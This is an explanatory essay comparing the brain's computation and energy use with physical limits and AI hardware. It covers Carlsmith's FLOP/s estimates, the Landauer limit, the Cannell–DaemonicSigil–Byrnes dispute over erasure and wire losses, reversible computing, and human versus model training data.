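In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his findings, Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, an artificial network, classifies a picture with about 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guesses how much more computation the network would need to see as well as a person, and how much of the brain does comparable work. If the network needs 100 times more and the share is 0.01 to 0.1 percent, the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His lowest and highest guesses give 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. He calls these inputs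 "very made-up", so the estimate's agreement with his mechanistic range is weak evidence for either.

### Ceilings from energy and communication

The brain's energy supply gives a rough upper bound on how many operations it performs. At body temperature, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, so 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If each FLOP erases 8 bits, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s. This limit applies only to ordinary digital arithmetic, and the brain's steps need not resemble FLOPs. A process might erase few bits and still take a lot of computation to simulate. Several experts nevertheless told Carlsmith they were confident that matching the brain would take far less than 10^21 FLOP/s.

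Carlsmith's last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step between two points in a network, and put the brain at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. Top supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second, and a brain with the same ratio would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano thought that the brain's communication was no better than a V100 GPU's, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Both estimates depend on the brain having the same ratio of computing to communication as a machine built for other purposes, and Carlsmith hadn't checked either one.

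Overall, he judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. At best, all four methods give an upper bound on the minimum. Open Philanthropy reports that he found the arguments for a smaller number more compelling than those for a larger one.

### When faster steps mean fewer of them

Yudkowsky argues that the minimum number of operations must be lower than the brain's own count because neurons are slow. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* cites a rule of thumb from neuroscience that anything a brain does on the timescale of perception takes at most 100 sequential steps. A chip can take a billion sequential steps a second. A fast processor can imitate 1,000 slow ones by doing each one's job in turn, but 1,000 slow ones can't always imitate a fast one, because each step may need the result of the step before.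 Yudkowsky compares the brain to a spreadsheet program on a computer that runs at only 100 steps a second. Such a computer might need a billion processors to keep up, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently take so much work.

One fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but this doesn't save any operations. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions on one fast processor. A group of slow processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds, but they also perform 999 additions. In cases like this, a fast processor saves hardware or waiting time without changing the number of operations.

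The total falls when one result tells the machine which other work it can skip. Consider looking up a name in an alphabetical list of *n* names, with time for only *k* rounds of comparisons. A good plan is to divide the remaining names into equal parts in each round and find out which part contains the name. The total number of comparisons is then about

$$k\,(n^{1/k} - 1)$$

For a million names, a single round takes almost a million comparisons. Two rounds take about 2,000 in total, four take about 120, and twenty take 20. A limit of very few steps is therefore very wasteful in this case, but twenty steps are enough to avoid the waste, and a brain has time for 100 steps.

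Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much of intelligence involves tasks for which the method with the fewest operations is a much longer chain of steps than the brain has time for. Running a computer program step by step and doing a long calculation are such tasks, but perception may not be. The brain can also run longer chains when it has more time, since an hour at 100 steps a second allows 360,000 steps. General intelligence includes some tasks with very long chains, so some saving seems likely, but we can't tell from the argument whether it would be 10 percent or a factor of a million.

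Cannell draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. People can recognise a complex scene in between a dozen and a hundred sequential steps, and Cannell takes this as evidence that the brain's circuits use close to the fewest steps possible. Even if he is right, a method with few sequential steps can use a very large number of operations. For example, the fastest way to search a list of a million names is to compare them all at once, but this also uses the most operations.

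### Precise and noisy operations

Yudkowsky similarly argues that a precise machine can easily imitate a noisy one, but a noisy machine can imitate a precise one only inefficiently. Neurons could in principle be wired to add two 16-bit numbers exactly, and this would be more efficient than a person working out 16,986 + 11,398. He thinks the neurons would still need more synapses than a chip needs transistors, because synapses are unreliable. At some synapses, a spike releases neurotransmitter less than one time in ten.

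Averaging many noisy units improves precision slowly. If their errors are independent, the error in the average of *N* units shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many units. Going from 4 bits to 16 would take 4^12, or about 17 million, times as many. Digital circuits avoid the problem by handling each binary digit separately. Neurons could do the same, though they would need extra components to correct their errors. A computer imitating a brain can reproduce its noise by drawing random numbers, which Christiano expected to take little computation for synapses. Many network models leave the noise out and still work.

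How much this matters depends on the precision a task needs. The premise is sound for arithmetic but doubtful for much of what brains do. Cannell calculates that an 8-bit multiplication in noisy analogue hardware takes about 100,000 charge carriers, such as ions or electrons, and that digital multipliers start to become more efficient at about that precision. Measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, suggest a precision of about 5 bits. For work at that level, a synapse may be better than a digital circuit, whose exactness would be wasted.

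Noise could still be forcing the brain to use many duplicate neurons. Recordings of local networks with thousands of neurons show activity that varies along only about ten independent dimensions. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable, probably because one neuron can't do it reliably. If so, a digital machine could replace many of them with a single number. The saving might be smaller than the recordings suggest, because laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks that may need only ten dimensions. Carlsmith put this possibility at the top of his list for further investigation.

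### The cost of memory

Cannell mainly objects that counting operations leaves out most of the resources a computation uses. Each operation in a neural network needs a stored weight, which the machine has to fetch. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimetres, so a purely serial computer of that size can fetch only about three billion weights a second from random places in its memory. If a second of human thought takes 10^15 operations, each with its own weight, that computer would need almost four days to imitate it.

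AI chips avoid this delay by performing many operations at once, but they run short of memory. Cannell estimates that one graphics processor of 2021 could perform a brain-sized network's operations at the brain's speed, but that it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. At 5 bits for each of 2 × 10^14 synapses, the weights take up 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. An engineer would need about 1,000 processors just to hold them. Moving every weight about 3 centimetres from memory to processor once would use

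$$10^{15}\ \text{bits} \times 10^{-19}\ \text{J per bit per nm} \times 3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{nm} = 3{,}000\ \text{J}$$

At 100 passes a second, this takes 300 kilowatts, the power used by 15,000 brains. One such processor draws about 300 watts, so moving the weights would take about 1,000 times as much power as the processor itself. In a brain, only the neurons' outputs have to travel such distances.

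Running 1,000 copies of the network as a batch would spread this power use across them. Cannell estimates that each copy would then use a kilowatt or less, which is still up to 50 times what a brain uses.

This is a good reason not to treat FLOP/s as the only resource that matters, as Carlsmith acknowledged. But Cannell's calculation doesn't set a minimum number of operations. It applies to a network with as many weights as the brain has synapses, and he says he isn't addressing how well the brain's software suits its tasks. A better program might need fewer operations and fewer weights. It might also need fewer operations but more memory, for instance by storing answers instead of recomputing them, and then the whole machine could be more expensive despite the gain in computation.

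### Whether a brain could lose neurons

If a machine could do without many of the brain's neurons, it would need less memory as well as less computation. Engineers often shrink a trained network by pruning it, which means deleting the connections or units that contribute least. Carlsmith cites a compression tool that produced an image classifier 22 times smaller than a standard one, with a drop in accuracy of 4.6 to 7 percent. The same reduction would cut Cannell's 1,000 processors to about 45 and his 300 kilowatts to about 14. But the compressed classifier was only 4 times smaller than another network that had been designed to be compact, and nobody knows whether the brain is more like the standard network or the compact one.

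People missing large parts of their brains provide limited evidence that fewer operations would do. The cerebellum contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, yet a few people are born without one, and some of them reportedly have close to normal intelligence. But the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass, and people without one often have trouble controlling their movements. In a study of 53 patients who had one hemisphere removed to treat severe seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of them. However, a hemisphere that causes constant seizures may not have been contributing much before the operation. Carlsmith expects that some human tasks do need most of the brain, and he doubts that leaving parts out would reduce his estimates by even a factor of ten.

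Chips also waste operations. Cerebras, a chip maker, estimated that 50 to 98 percent of the multiplications in AI systems on ordinary hardware are wasted because one of the numbers is zero. Accounting for this waste makes comparisons between the brain and today's chips fairer to the brain, but it doesn't change how much more efficient than the brain general intelligence could be.

A more serious problem for the pruning argument is that a brain has to keep learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may need all its neurons and synapses to find good solutions while it learns, and fewer once it has found them. Engineers likewise tend to train a large network first and prune it afterwards. A pruned brain might keep every skill it had but be worse at learning new ones, and it would then be less competent than the original.

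## How close the brain is to the physical limits on energy use

A machine could perform as many operations as a brain on less power if it used less energy for each one. Physics sets a minimum energy for one kind of operation, erasing information, and several writers have compared the brain's energy use with that minimum. Their estimates range from 1.26 times the minimum to about a million times. The writers disagree about how many bits the brain erases and what kind of machine makes a fair comparison.

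### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Any object with two distinguishable states can store a bit. To erase the bit, a machine puts the object into a standard state, usually 0, whatever state it was in before, so two possible starting states lead to the same final state. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so in a closed system, different starting states always lead to different final states. The difference between an old 0 and an old 1 therefore has to end up outside the memory, in the random motion of the surrounding atoms.

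Physicists count the available states with entropy, *S* = *k* ln *W*. Here *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements a system could be in, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit halves *W* for the memory, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. Adding an amount of heat *Q* to surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, and therefore

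$$Q \geq kT \ln 2$$

This is the Landauer limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Popular summaries often treat information and entropy as the same thing, and *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle*, an explanatory essay, examines what "entropy" means in these summaries. In this derivation, entropy measures how many states the memory might be in, so a memory that is certain to hold only zeros has nothing to erase.

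At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the limit is

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J per bit}$$

This is so little heat that nobody measured it until 2012. In that experiment, physicists used a laser to create two neighbouring energy wells and tracked a tiny bead as it flipped between them (Johnston, 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*).

The limit is lower at lower temperatures, but refrigerating a computer doesn't help. The refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and the energy for this cancels the saving. Only a machine in naturally cold surroundings would benefit.

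Twenty watts could pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at body temperature. To see how far the brain is from the limit, we need to know how many erasures it performs. Suppose that its work is equivalent to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's range, and that each FLOP erases 10 bits. Then the brain uses between

$$\frac{7 \times 10^{21}}{10^{13} \times 10} = 7 \times 10^{7} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{7 \times 10^{21}}{10^{17} \times 10} = 7 \times 10^{3}$$

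times the minimum, or between 70 million and 7,000. The 10 erasures per FLOP are a guess. With 100 instead, both numbers would be ten times smaller.

### Where the published distances come from

The 2026 modelling paper that puts the brain at 1.26 times its limit shares this figure with an earlier paper, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025), which gives the full calculation. Ma and Guo estimate how many different patterns of activity the brain's neurons could store, and they count two patterns as different if the timing of a spike differs by a single Planck time (5.4 × 10^-44 seconds), which they take as the physical limit on how finely time can be divided. A spike lasts about a millisecond, roughly 10^40 times as long.

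On this basis, the brain could store 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. Ma and Guo then assume that it works through the entire store every 50 milliseconds, which they convert to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 64-bit precision. If each FLOP erases 128 bits, the minimum power is

$$6.24 \times 10^{18} \times 128 \times 2.97 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J} \approx 2.37\ \text{W}$$

They compare this 2.37 watts with the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication, which is about 1.3 times as much.

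Nothing known about neurons suggests that they can use timing this fine. Ma and Guo say that the real limit on timing is unknown, and suggest that it might lie between attoseconds and picoseconds (10^-18 to 10^-12 seconds). They also give a more conservative estimate of the brain's storage, 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, which still assumes Planck-time precision. With that estimate, the same calculation puts the brain at about 1,100 times the limit instead of 1.26 times. Ma and Guo also present the close match as support for their model of the brain, so it isn't independent evidence that the brain is efficient.

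The figure of about a million comes from Sharma, who makes the opposite simplification by treating each operation as if it erased only one bit. He compares his range for the brain, 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, with the 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule that the limit allows at room temperature. The gap is a factor of 70,000 to 7 million, which he describes as about six orders of magnitude. He warns that the comparison is only qualitative because a FLOP involves many bits. If each operation erased 10 bits, the gap would be a factor of 7,000 to 700,000.

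Yudkowsky gives no calculation for his claim that the brain uses half a million times the minimum energy physics allows. Cannell's 2023 essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes his reason, which is that after every spike, each section of a neuron's fibres has to move thousands of ions back across its membrane before it can carry another. If he is right, the work of a 20-watt brain requires about 1.3 × 10^16 erasures a second, or about 130 for each synaptic operation if the brain performs 10^14 of these a second. That number is plausible for a low-precision multiplication, but nobody has shown that it is right.

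| Estimate | Power counted | Erasures per second | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Guo | 3 W | 8 × 10^20 | 1.26 |
| Cannell | 10 W | uses a different minimum | about 10 |
| Yudkowsky | 20 W (assumed here) | 1.3 × 10^16 (inferred) | 500,000 |
| Sharma | 20 W | 10^15 to 10^17 | 70,000 to 7 million |

The power differs by less than a factor of seven across these estimates, while the number of erasures differs by a factor of almost a million, so most of the disagreement is about how much computing the brain does. Cannell's figure is the exception, because he doesn't measure the brain against *kT* ln 2.

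### Cannell's minimum for a conventional machine

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) estimates the minimum energy a conventional machine would need to do a brain's work. This minimum is much higher than the Landauer limit because it includes the energy needed to make bits reliable, multiply with enough precision, and send signals along wires.

A stored bit needs protection from heat. Atoms constantly jostle one another, and a bit flips by accident if a random kick carries it over the energy barrier between 0 and 1. The chance of this is roughly

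$$p \approx e^{-E/kT}$$

where *E* is the height of the barrier. A barrier of *kT* ln 2 makes *p* equal to one half, so the memory would be no better than a coin toss. A barrier of one electronvolt (eV), which is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules or about 40 times *kT* at room temperature, brings the chance down to around 10^-17. Ordinary circuits lose the whole of this energy when they erase a bit. Cannell therefore takes about 1 eV as the realistic minimum for a fast, reliable erasure, which is more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

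He treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by an amount of charge instead of by separate digits. At somewhat less than 0.1 eV for each of the 100,000 or so ions that 8-bit precision requires, one multiplication takes about 6,000 eV. For 10^14 synaptic operations a second, the minimum power is

$$10^{14} \times 6{,}000 \times 1.6 \times 10^{-19}\ \text{J} \approx 0.1\ \text{W}$$

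and for 10^15 it is about 1 watt. Cannell adds that the predicted number of ions matches estimates of how many cross the membrane at a real synapse.

This part of the minimum depends heavily on the assumed precision. An operation at 5 bits, roughly the precision of synapses in the hippocampus, would need 64 times less energy than one at 8 bits, because removing each bit cuts the number of ions to a quarter. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but he expects this to lower the average energy much less than the median, since the most precise synapses use most of the energy.

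Cannell models an axon or a metal wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Passing a bit from one tile to the next uses about as much energy as a switch, or around 10^-19 joules. That is 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), which might fall to 10 femtojoules with less reliable signals and complex error correction. Cannell assumes that the brain's wiring carries an average of 10 bits a second, and he estimates that it needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. His figures imply about a billion metres of axons and dendrites.

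Cannell's estimated minimum for synapses and wiring together is between 0.2 and 2 watts. He puts the brain's power at 10 watts, which would be 5 to 50 times that minimum. He summarises this as within an order of magnitude or so.

### Whether reliable and precise bits need more energy

Cannell used these results in April 2023 to argue that Yudkowsky was wrong about the brain and about how suddenly AI could improve. DaemonicSigil replied the same day in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), arguing that none of Cannell's additions to the Landauer limit come from thermodynamics. The energy that holds a bit in place doesn't have to become heat, because a suitable machine can recover most of it when erasing the bit. Only *kT* ln 2 is unavoidable, however reliable the bit has to be.

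DaemonicSigil also points out that a multiplier doesn't have to be analogue. If a digital machine multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards both, it erases 16 bits. At about 0.02 eV each, this requires

$$2 \times 8 \times 0.02\ \text{eV} = 0.32\ \text{eV}$$

which is almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000 eV. However, this calculation assumes that the multiplier erases nothing while it works. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them lose information at every step. So 0.32 eV is a sound minimum for the laws of physics, but only an unusual machine could approach it.

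Cannell replied that he meant conventional, irreversible computers. He said these are the only kind people know how to build, and that the brain is one of them. He thought Yudkowsky must have meant the same, since a machine that avoided erasing bits wouldn't be pumping ions. When another commenter said that leaving out this qualification was "importantly misleading", Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

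Two days after the exchange began, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Cannell's technical claims. In the announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he sided with Cannell. He found DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing because it relied on exotic machines that Cannell had explicitly excluded.

A commenter there doubted that a synapse could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit. About 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry a signal across it, and thousands of ions then flow through the membrane before the cell pumps them out again. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it stores a weight, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. Cannell added that an analogue device needs many particles to do this precisely. The commenter replied that this still didn't explain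 why so many were necessary.

Cannell's answer works if the job has to be done by counting particles, because precision then requires a large number of them. But a digital device can represent 256 values with 8 two-state parts, so we can infer little about the minimum for other designs from the number of particles in a synapse.

DaemonicSigil tested the claim about reliability with a simulation in *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). A particle sits in one of two low-energy states separated by a high barrier. The method from Landauer's original paper raises the energy of one state until the particle can get over the barrier, which took about 20 *kT*. A more efficient method slowly lowers the barrier first, lets the particle spread out, and then pushes it into the desired state. This took 0.81 *kT*, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.69 *kT*, and left an error probability of only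 10^-15, but it lasted 1,200 times as long as the particle's characteristic time for jumping between states.

Cannell objected that the 0.81 *kT* was an average over many attempts, while a computer needs every erasure to work. But the average is of the energy used, which varies between attempts, and almost every attempt in the simulation succeeds. Cannell also doubted that a machine could raise and lower the barrier without losing energy elsewhere. This is a better objection, because the simulation doesn't include the machinery that controls the barrier.

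Mike Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whose work both sides had cited, later joined the discussion and explained that his figure of about 1 eV was for conventional designs that throw away the signal's energy. More complicated methods can in theory get closer to *kT* ln 2, though they generally take longer, and most analyses of them leave out the energy needed to control the process. Cannell's 1 eV is therefore wrong as a claim about physical law, though it describes ordinary circuits well.

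### Whether wires have a minimum

The Landauer limit applies to erasing a bit, and moving a bit doesn't by itself erase it. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The question is whether a signal on an ordinary wire is more like the hard drive or like Cannell's chain of tiles.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, accepts that copying a bit onto a memory that already holds another bit must release heat. The two bits can start in four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) but can end only in 00 or 11. If a wire really were a row of separate bits that copied one another, each step would therefore have to release a minimum amount of heat.

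But Byrnes argues that different parts of a wire never hold different values. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time, because electrical signals travel so fast. There are therefore no extra combinations of values to eliminate, and no minimum energy per nanometre.

He explains the large losses in real chips by a mismatch of voltages. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably at room temperature. A wire could carry a clear signal on about 0.7 millivolts, but engineers use the same voltage for both because it is much simpler. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the excess is

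$$\left(\frac{500}{0.7}\right)^2 \approx 500{,}000$$

which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude. His rough estimate of the losses at 500 millivolts is close to Cannell's supposed limit. He considers this a coincidence, while Cannell had taken the agreement between his limit and actual chips as strong support for the tile model.

A commenter called spxtr looked for a real wire that broke the limit. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, spxtr chose a 100-metre coaxial cable, a type that engineers use for radio signals, and supposed that someone fed it 1 watt at 5 gigahertz. By spxtr's figures, 0.906 watts turn into heat along the way. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel shows that the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is

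$$\frac{0.906\ \text{W}}{1.6 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bits/s} \times 10^{5}\ \text{mm}} \approx 0.05\ \text{fJ per bit per mm}$$

The supposed minimum was 10, about 200 times as much.

The formula gives the maximum rate for a perfect transmitter and receiver, and real equipment would achieve less. But even at a tenth of that rate, the loss would be about 0.5 femtojoules, well below 10. The example shows that wires in general have no minimum loss of 10 femtojoules per millimetre, and it fits Byrnes's account much better than it fits the tile model. It doesn't show that chip designers could easily reduce their losses, because a coaxial cable is far too thick to use inside a chip.

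In July 2023, Gietelink Oldenziel awarded prizes to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the limit on a cable. He had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but wrote that he was now much more sceptical and that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still thought many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain and computer design were sensible. He described himself as a layman and had promised to reward new arguments whether or not they were right, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the arguments themselves.

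The participants also disagreed about whether a smaller brain would save energy. Shorter wires lose less energy, and Cannell estimates that the brain's radius is 10 to 100 times larger than it strictly needs to be. He argues that heat prevents it from being much smaller, and calculates that the surface of a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it produced the same heat. One critic answered that this calculation assumes the brain cools only by radiation, when blood carries the heat away, and that a brain with shorter wires would produce less heat. Cannell doubted that coolant could remove the heat fast enough, since a given flow can carry only a limited amount. His figure of 1,180 kelvin is clearly too high for a machine with liquid cooling, but neither side worked out how small such a machine could be.

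### Energy for computing and for communication

If most of the brain's energy goes into sending signals, the dispute about wires matters more than the one about erasing bits. William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) tried to separate the energy used for communication from the energy used for computation in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They counted spikes and neurotransmitter release as communication, and defined computation as what a neuron does when it combines the signals it receives and approaches the threshold for firing. They assigned about 3.5 watts to communication and about 0.1 watts to computation. Sharma cites their work for the rounder figure of 95 percent spent on communication.

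This division between communication and computation is open to dispute, because the strength of a synapse affects both how much signal it passes on and what the receiving neuron computes. A different boundary would move some of the energy from one category to the other, but only a very large shift would make computation the main use of energy.

The audit makes the figure of 1.26 even harder to accept. If the brain computes as much as Ma and Guo estimate, erasing bits alone would take at least 2.37 watts, about 24 times what Levy and Calvert assign to computation. Either the brain erases far fewer bits than Ma and Guo assume, or most of the erasing happens during what Levy and Calvert call communication.

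Levy and Calvert also compared a neuron's computational efficiency with the best that physics allows and found a gap of about 10^8. This is wider than any of the four distances in the table, even though it covers only computation, which uses the smaller part of the energy. Communication has no general minimum energy, so the Landauer limit gives no reason to think that the 3.5 watts spent on it are necessary. A brain made of living cells and salty water may still need close to that much. Axons can't carry a signal as metal wires do, because the voltage fades within a few millimetres unless the membrane keeps renewing it.

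### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer keeps enough information at every step to work out the previous one. Ordinary logic gates don't do this. An AND gate returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. A machine that keeps only the output has lost information and has to release heat. The Landauer limit doesn't apply if the machine also keeps the inputs, because it could then run the step backwards.

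Keeping every intermediate result would soon fill the memory. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, an overview of the theory, traces work on the problem to Charles Bennett, who in 1973 studied how to make more of an algorithm's steps reversible. His solution was to run the calculation forwards, copy the answer into blank memory, and run the calculation backwards. This returns the working memory to its original state without erasing it.

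Suppose a calculation produces a million leftover bits and an answer of 100 bits. An ordinary machine eventually has to erase all the leftovers, which at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-15 joules of heat. A reversible machine has to erase only the 100-bit answer, once it is no longer needed, so the minimum is 10,000 times lower. But it takes about twice as many steps and needs memory for a million bits while it works. Later researchers found ways to reduce the memory needed by taking more steps.

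Noise is a more serious problem. An ordinary circuit restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which removes small errors before they build up. Removing an error erases information, which uses energy even in a reversible machine. Cannell argues that such a machine would either gradually lose its data or use a lot of energy correcting errors. He also expects it to be larger, slower and much more sensitive to disturbance. These are reasons to doubt that reversible computers will be practical on Earth, but they don't establish a new minimum for energy use, because the energy needed for correction depends on how often errors occur, and better hardware could make them rarer.

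Reversible computing is still a research subject, and all the AI chips in Sharma's 2026 comparison are conventional. Frank, who would like more people to work on reversible computing, writes that "lots of work still needs to be done" to prove that any of the ideas are practical. He also thinks it is more promising than finding better ways to erase bits, because a machine that rarely erases bits would gain little from erasing them more efficiently.

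### The room left in ordinary chips

A chip can also be compared with either kind of minimum. Sharma assumes that AI hardware in real use performs about 10^12 operations per joule. If each is a 16-bit multiplication that discards its two inputs, it has to erase 32 bits, and the chip is

$$\frac{3.5 \times 10^{20}}{10^{12} \times 32} \approx 10^{7}$$

times above the Landauer limit. Cannell, however, estimated in 2022 that graphics processors were only 10 to 100 times above the minimum for conventional devices. He counted the switches that such a chip makes and asked how little energy each could use. Transistors at the time moved a few hundred electrons per switch, and one electron would be the least possible. The wires between them would also need some energy, which is why he thought the true gap was closer to 10.

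The two figures are so far apart because a multiplication takes a great many switches, and the chip also has to fetch the numbers from memory. Cannell's method assumes all those switches are necessary. A chip with a better layout, or one that needed fewer switches for the same result, could exceed his limit with the same transistors.

Smaller transistors alone are unlikely to save much energy. Cannell cites a study of the end of conventional chip scaling, which found that a processor might eventually fit 100 times as many transistors into the same area but would be only about three times as energy-efficient. If all its transistors ran at full speed, it would draw about 10 kilowatts.

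Recent AI chips show a similar slowdown in the efficiency of arithmetic. By Sharma's figures, Nvidia's B200 has a peak rating of about 4 × 10^13 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, while its 2026 successor, the R200, has a rating of about 2.5 × 10^13. The R200 is faster, but it uses around 2 kilowatts, compared with about 1 for the B200. The efficiency gains Nvidia claims come from moving data rather than from arithmetic. The R200 can read about 22 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 8 for the B200, so it spends less time and energy waiting for data.

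The biggest saving anyone in the dispute identified comes from Byrnes, who calculated that lower voltages would cut the losses in a chip's wires by a factor of up to a million. This would need either a switch that works at about 1 millivolt or a microscopic converter at each transistor to raise the voltage. An IBM group worked on a converter made from materials that change shape under a voltage, but seems to have abandoned it. Another option is a tiny mechanical switch that moves to touch a contact. It could hold a charge of up to 1,000 electrons, so a small voltage would move it reliably. Byrnes thinks several such devices are possible in principle, but he doesn't expect any to reach commercial chips soon. Even if one did, the chip would still use energy on switching, so its total consumption would fall by much less than a factor of a million.

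### How many bits a mind has to erase

Suppose that physicists agreed on exactly how far the brain is from the Landauer limit. They still wouldn't know the improvement factor for energy, because a better mind might erase fewer bits. If the brain erases *N*_brain bits a second and the least that any equally competent system could erase is *N*_min, then a machine that reached the limit would improve on the brain by a factor of

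$$\frac{20\ \text{W}}{N_{\text{min}}\, kT \ln 2} = \frac{20\ \text{W}}{N_{\text{brain}}\, kT \ln 2} \times \frac{N_{\text{brain}}}{N_{\text{min}}}$$

Yudkowsky, Sharma, and Ma and Guo tried to estimate the first fraction on the right. The second depends on the brain's methods and cannot be estimated from thermodynamics.

In the earlier example of finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a machine that checks every entry uses 50,000 times as much energy as one that repeatedly halves the list, if every comparison erases the same number of bits and both machines operate exactly at the Landauer limit. The first machine is extremely wasteful because of its method, even though its hardware is perfect. A brain at 1.26 times its limit could also be using a wasteful method.

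The Landauer limit also allows for far larger gains than anyone has proposed. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits, after compression, over a lifetime of 64 years, or about 500,000 bits a second. At that rate, a perfectly reversible mind that never made errors and erased only what it had taken in would need about 1.5 × 10^-15 watts. A brain uses more than 10^16 times as much. Nobody knows how to build such a mind or has shown that one is possible.

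## How much training and data general intelligence needs

The improvement factor for training is the amount of computation or data a person uses between birth and adult competence, divided by the minimum needed to produce an equally competent mind by any method.

### The computation in a human upbringing

The standard estimate of lifetime-learning compute, 10^24 FLOP, assumes Carlsmith's central figure for the brain and about thirty years of learning. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) uses the same estimate. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the figure for the brain. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Counting 18 years of learning instead of thirty lowers the total by less than half.

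The total includes everything the brain does in that time, such as controlling the body during sleep, whether or not the person learns from it. For an AI model, developers count only the operations performed during training, not those the finished model performs for its users. A brain learns and works at the same time, so nobody can separate the two, and 10^24 FLOP is probably more than the learning alone required.

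### Words heard and words read

A child who hears two hours of speech a day at 200 words a minute hears 24,000 words a day, or about 160 million by the age of 18. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At two tokens per word, that is 7.5 trillion words, or nearly 50,000 times as many as the child hears.

Developers rarely publish this figure for newer models, but a rule of thumb gives a similar number. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A developer who followed this rule and used 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens.

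Some of the extra text gives models extra knowledge. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that by early 2023 the best models already had more general knowledge than any living person. A child who learns one or two languages and a little history uses less data partly because they are learning less.

Children also learn from much more than words. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 500,000 bits a second after compression, which comes to about 5 × 10^14 bits over thirty years. A fairly small language model can compress text to about 3 bits per token, so 15 trillion tokens contain about 4.5 × 10^13 bits. The person therefore receives about ten times as many bits as a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

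Neither ratio is a good measure of data efficiency. Counting bits understates people's efficiency, because most of the detail in a visual scene teaches a child nothing, and people who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent without it. Counting words leaves out everything a child learns by looking and touching. It does show that a person can become fluent in a language from a tiny fraction of the text that developers use, so 15 trillion tokens is a very poor guide to the minimum needed.

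### The estimate of 13 orders of magnitude

The best-known estimate of how much training could improve comes from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note. They estimate that better software, including better training data, could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion times. Effective compute is the computation an older method would need to get the same result. If a new method produces an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the same chips provide ten times as much effective compute.

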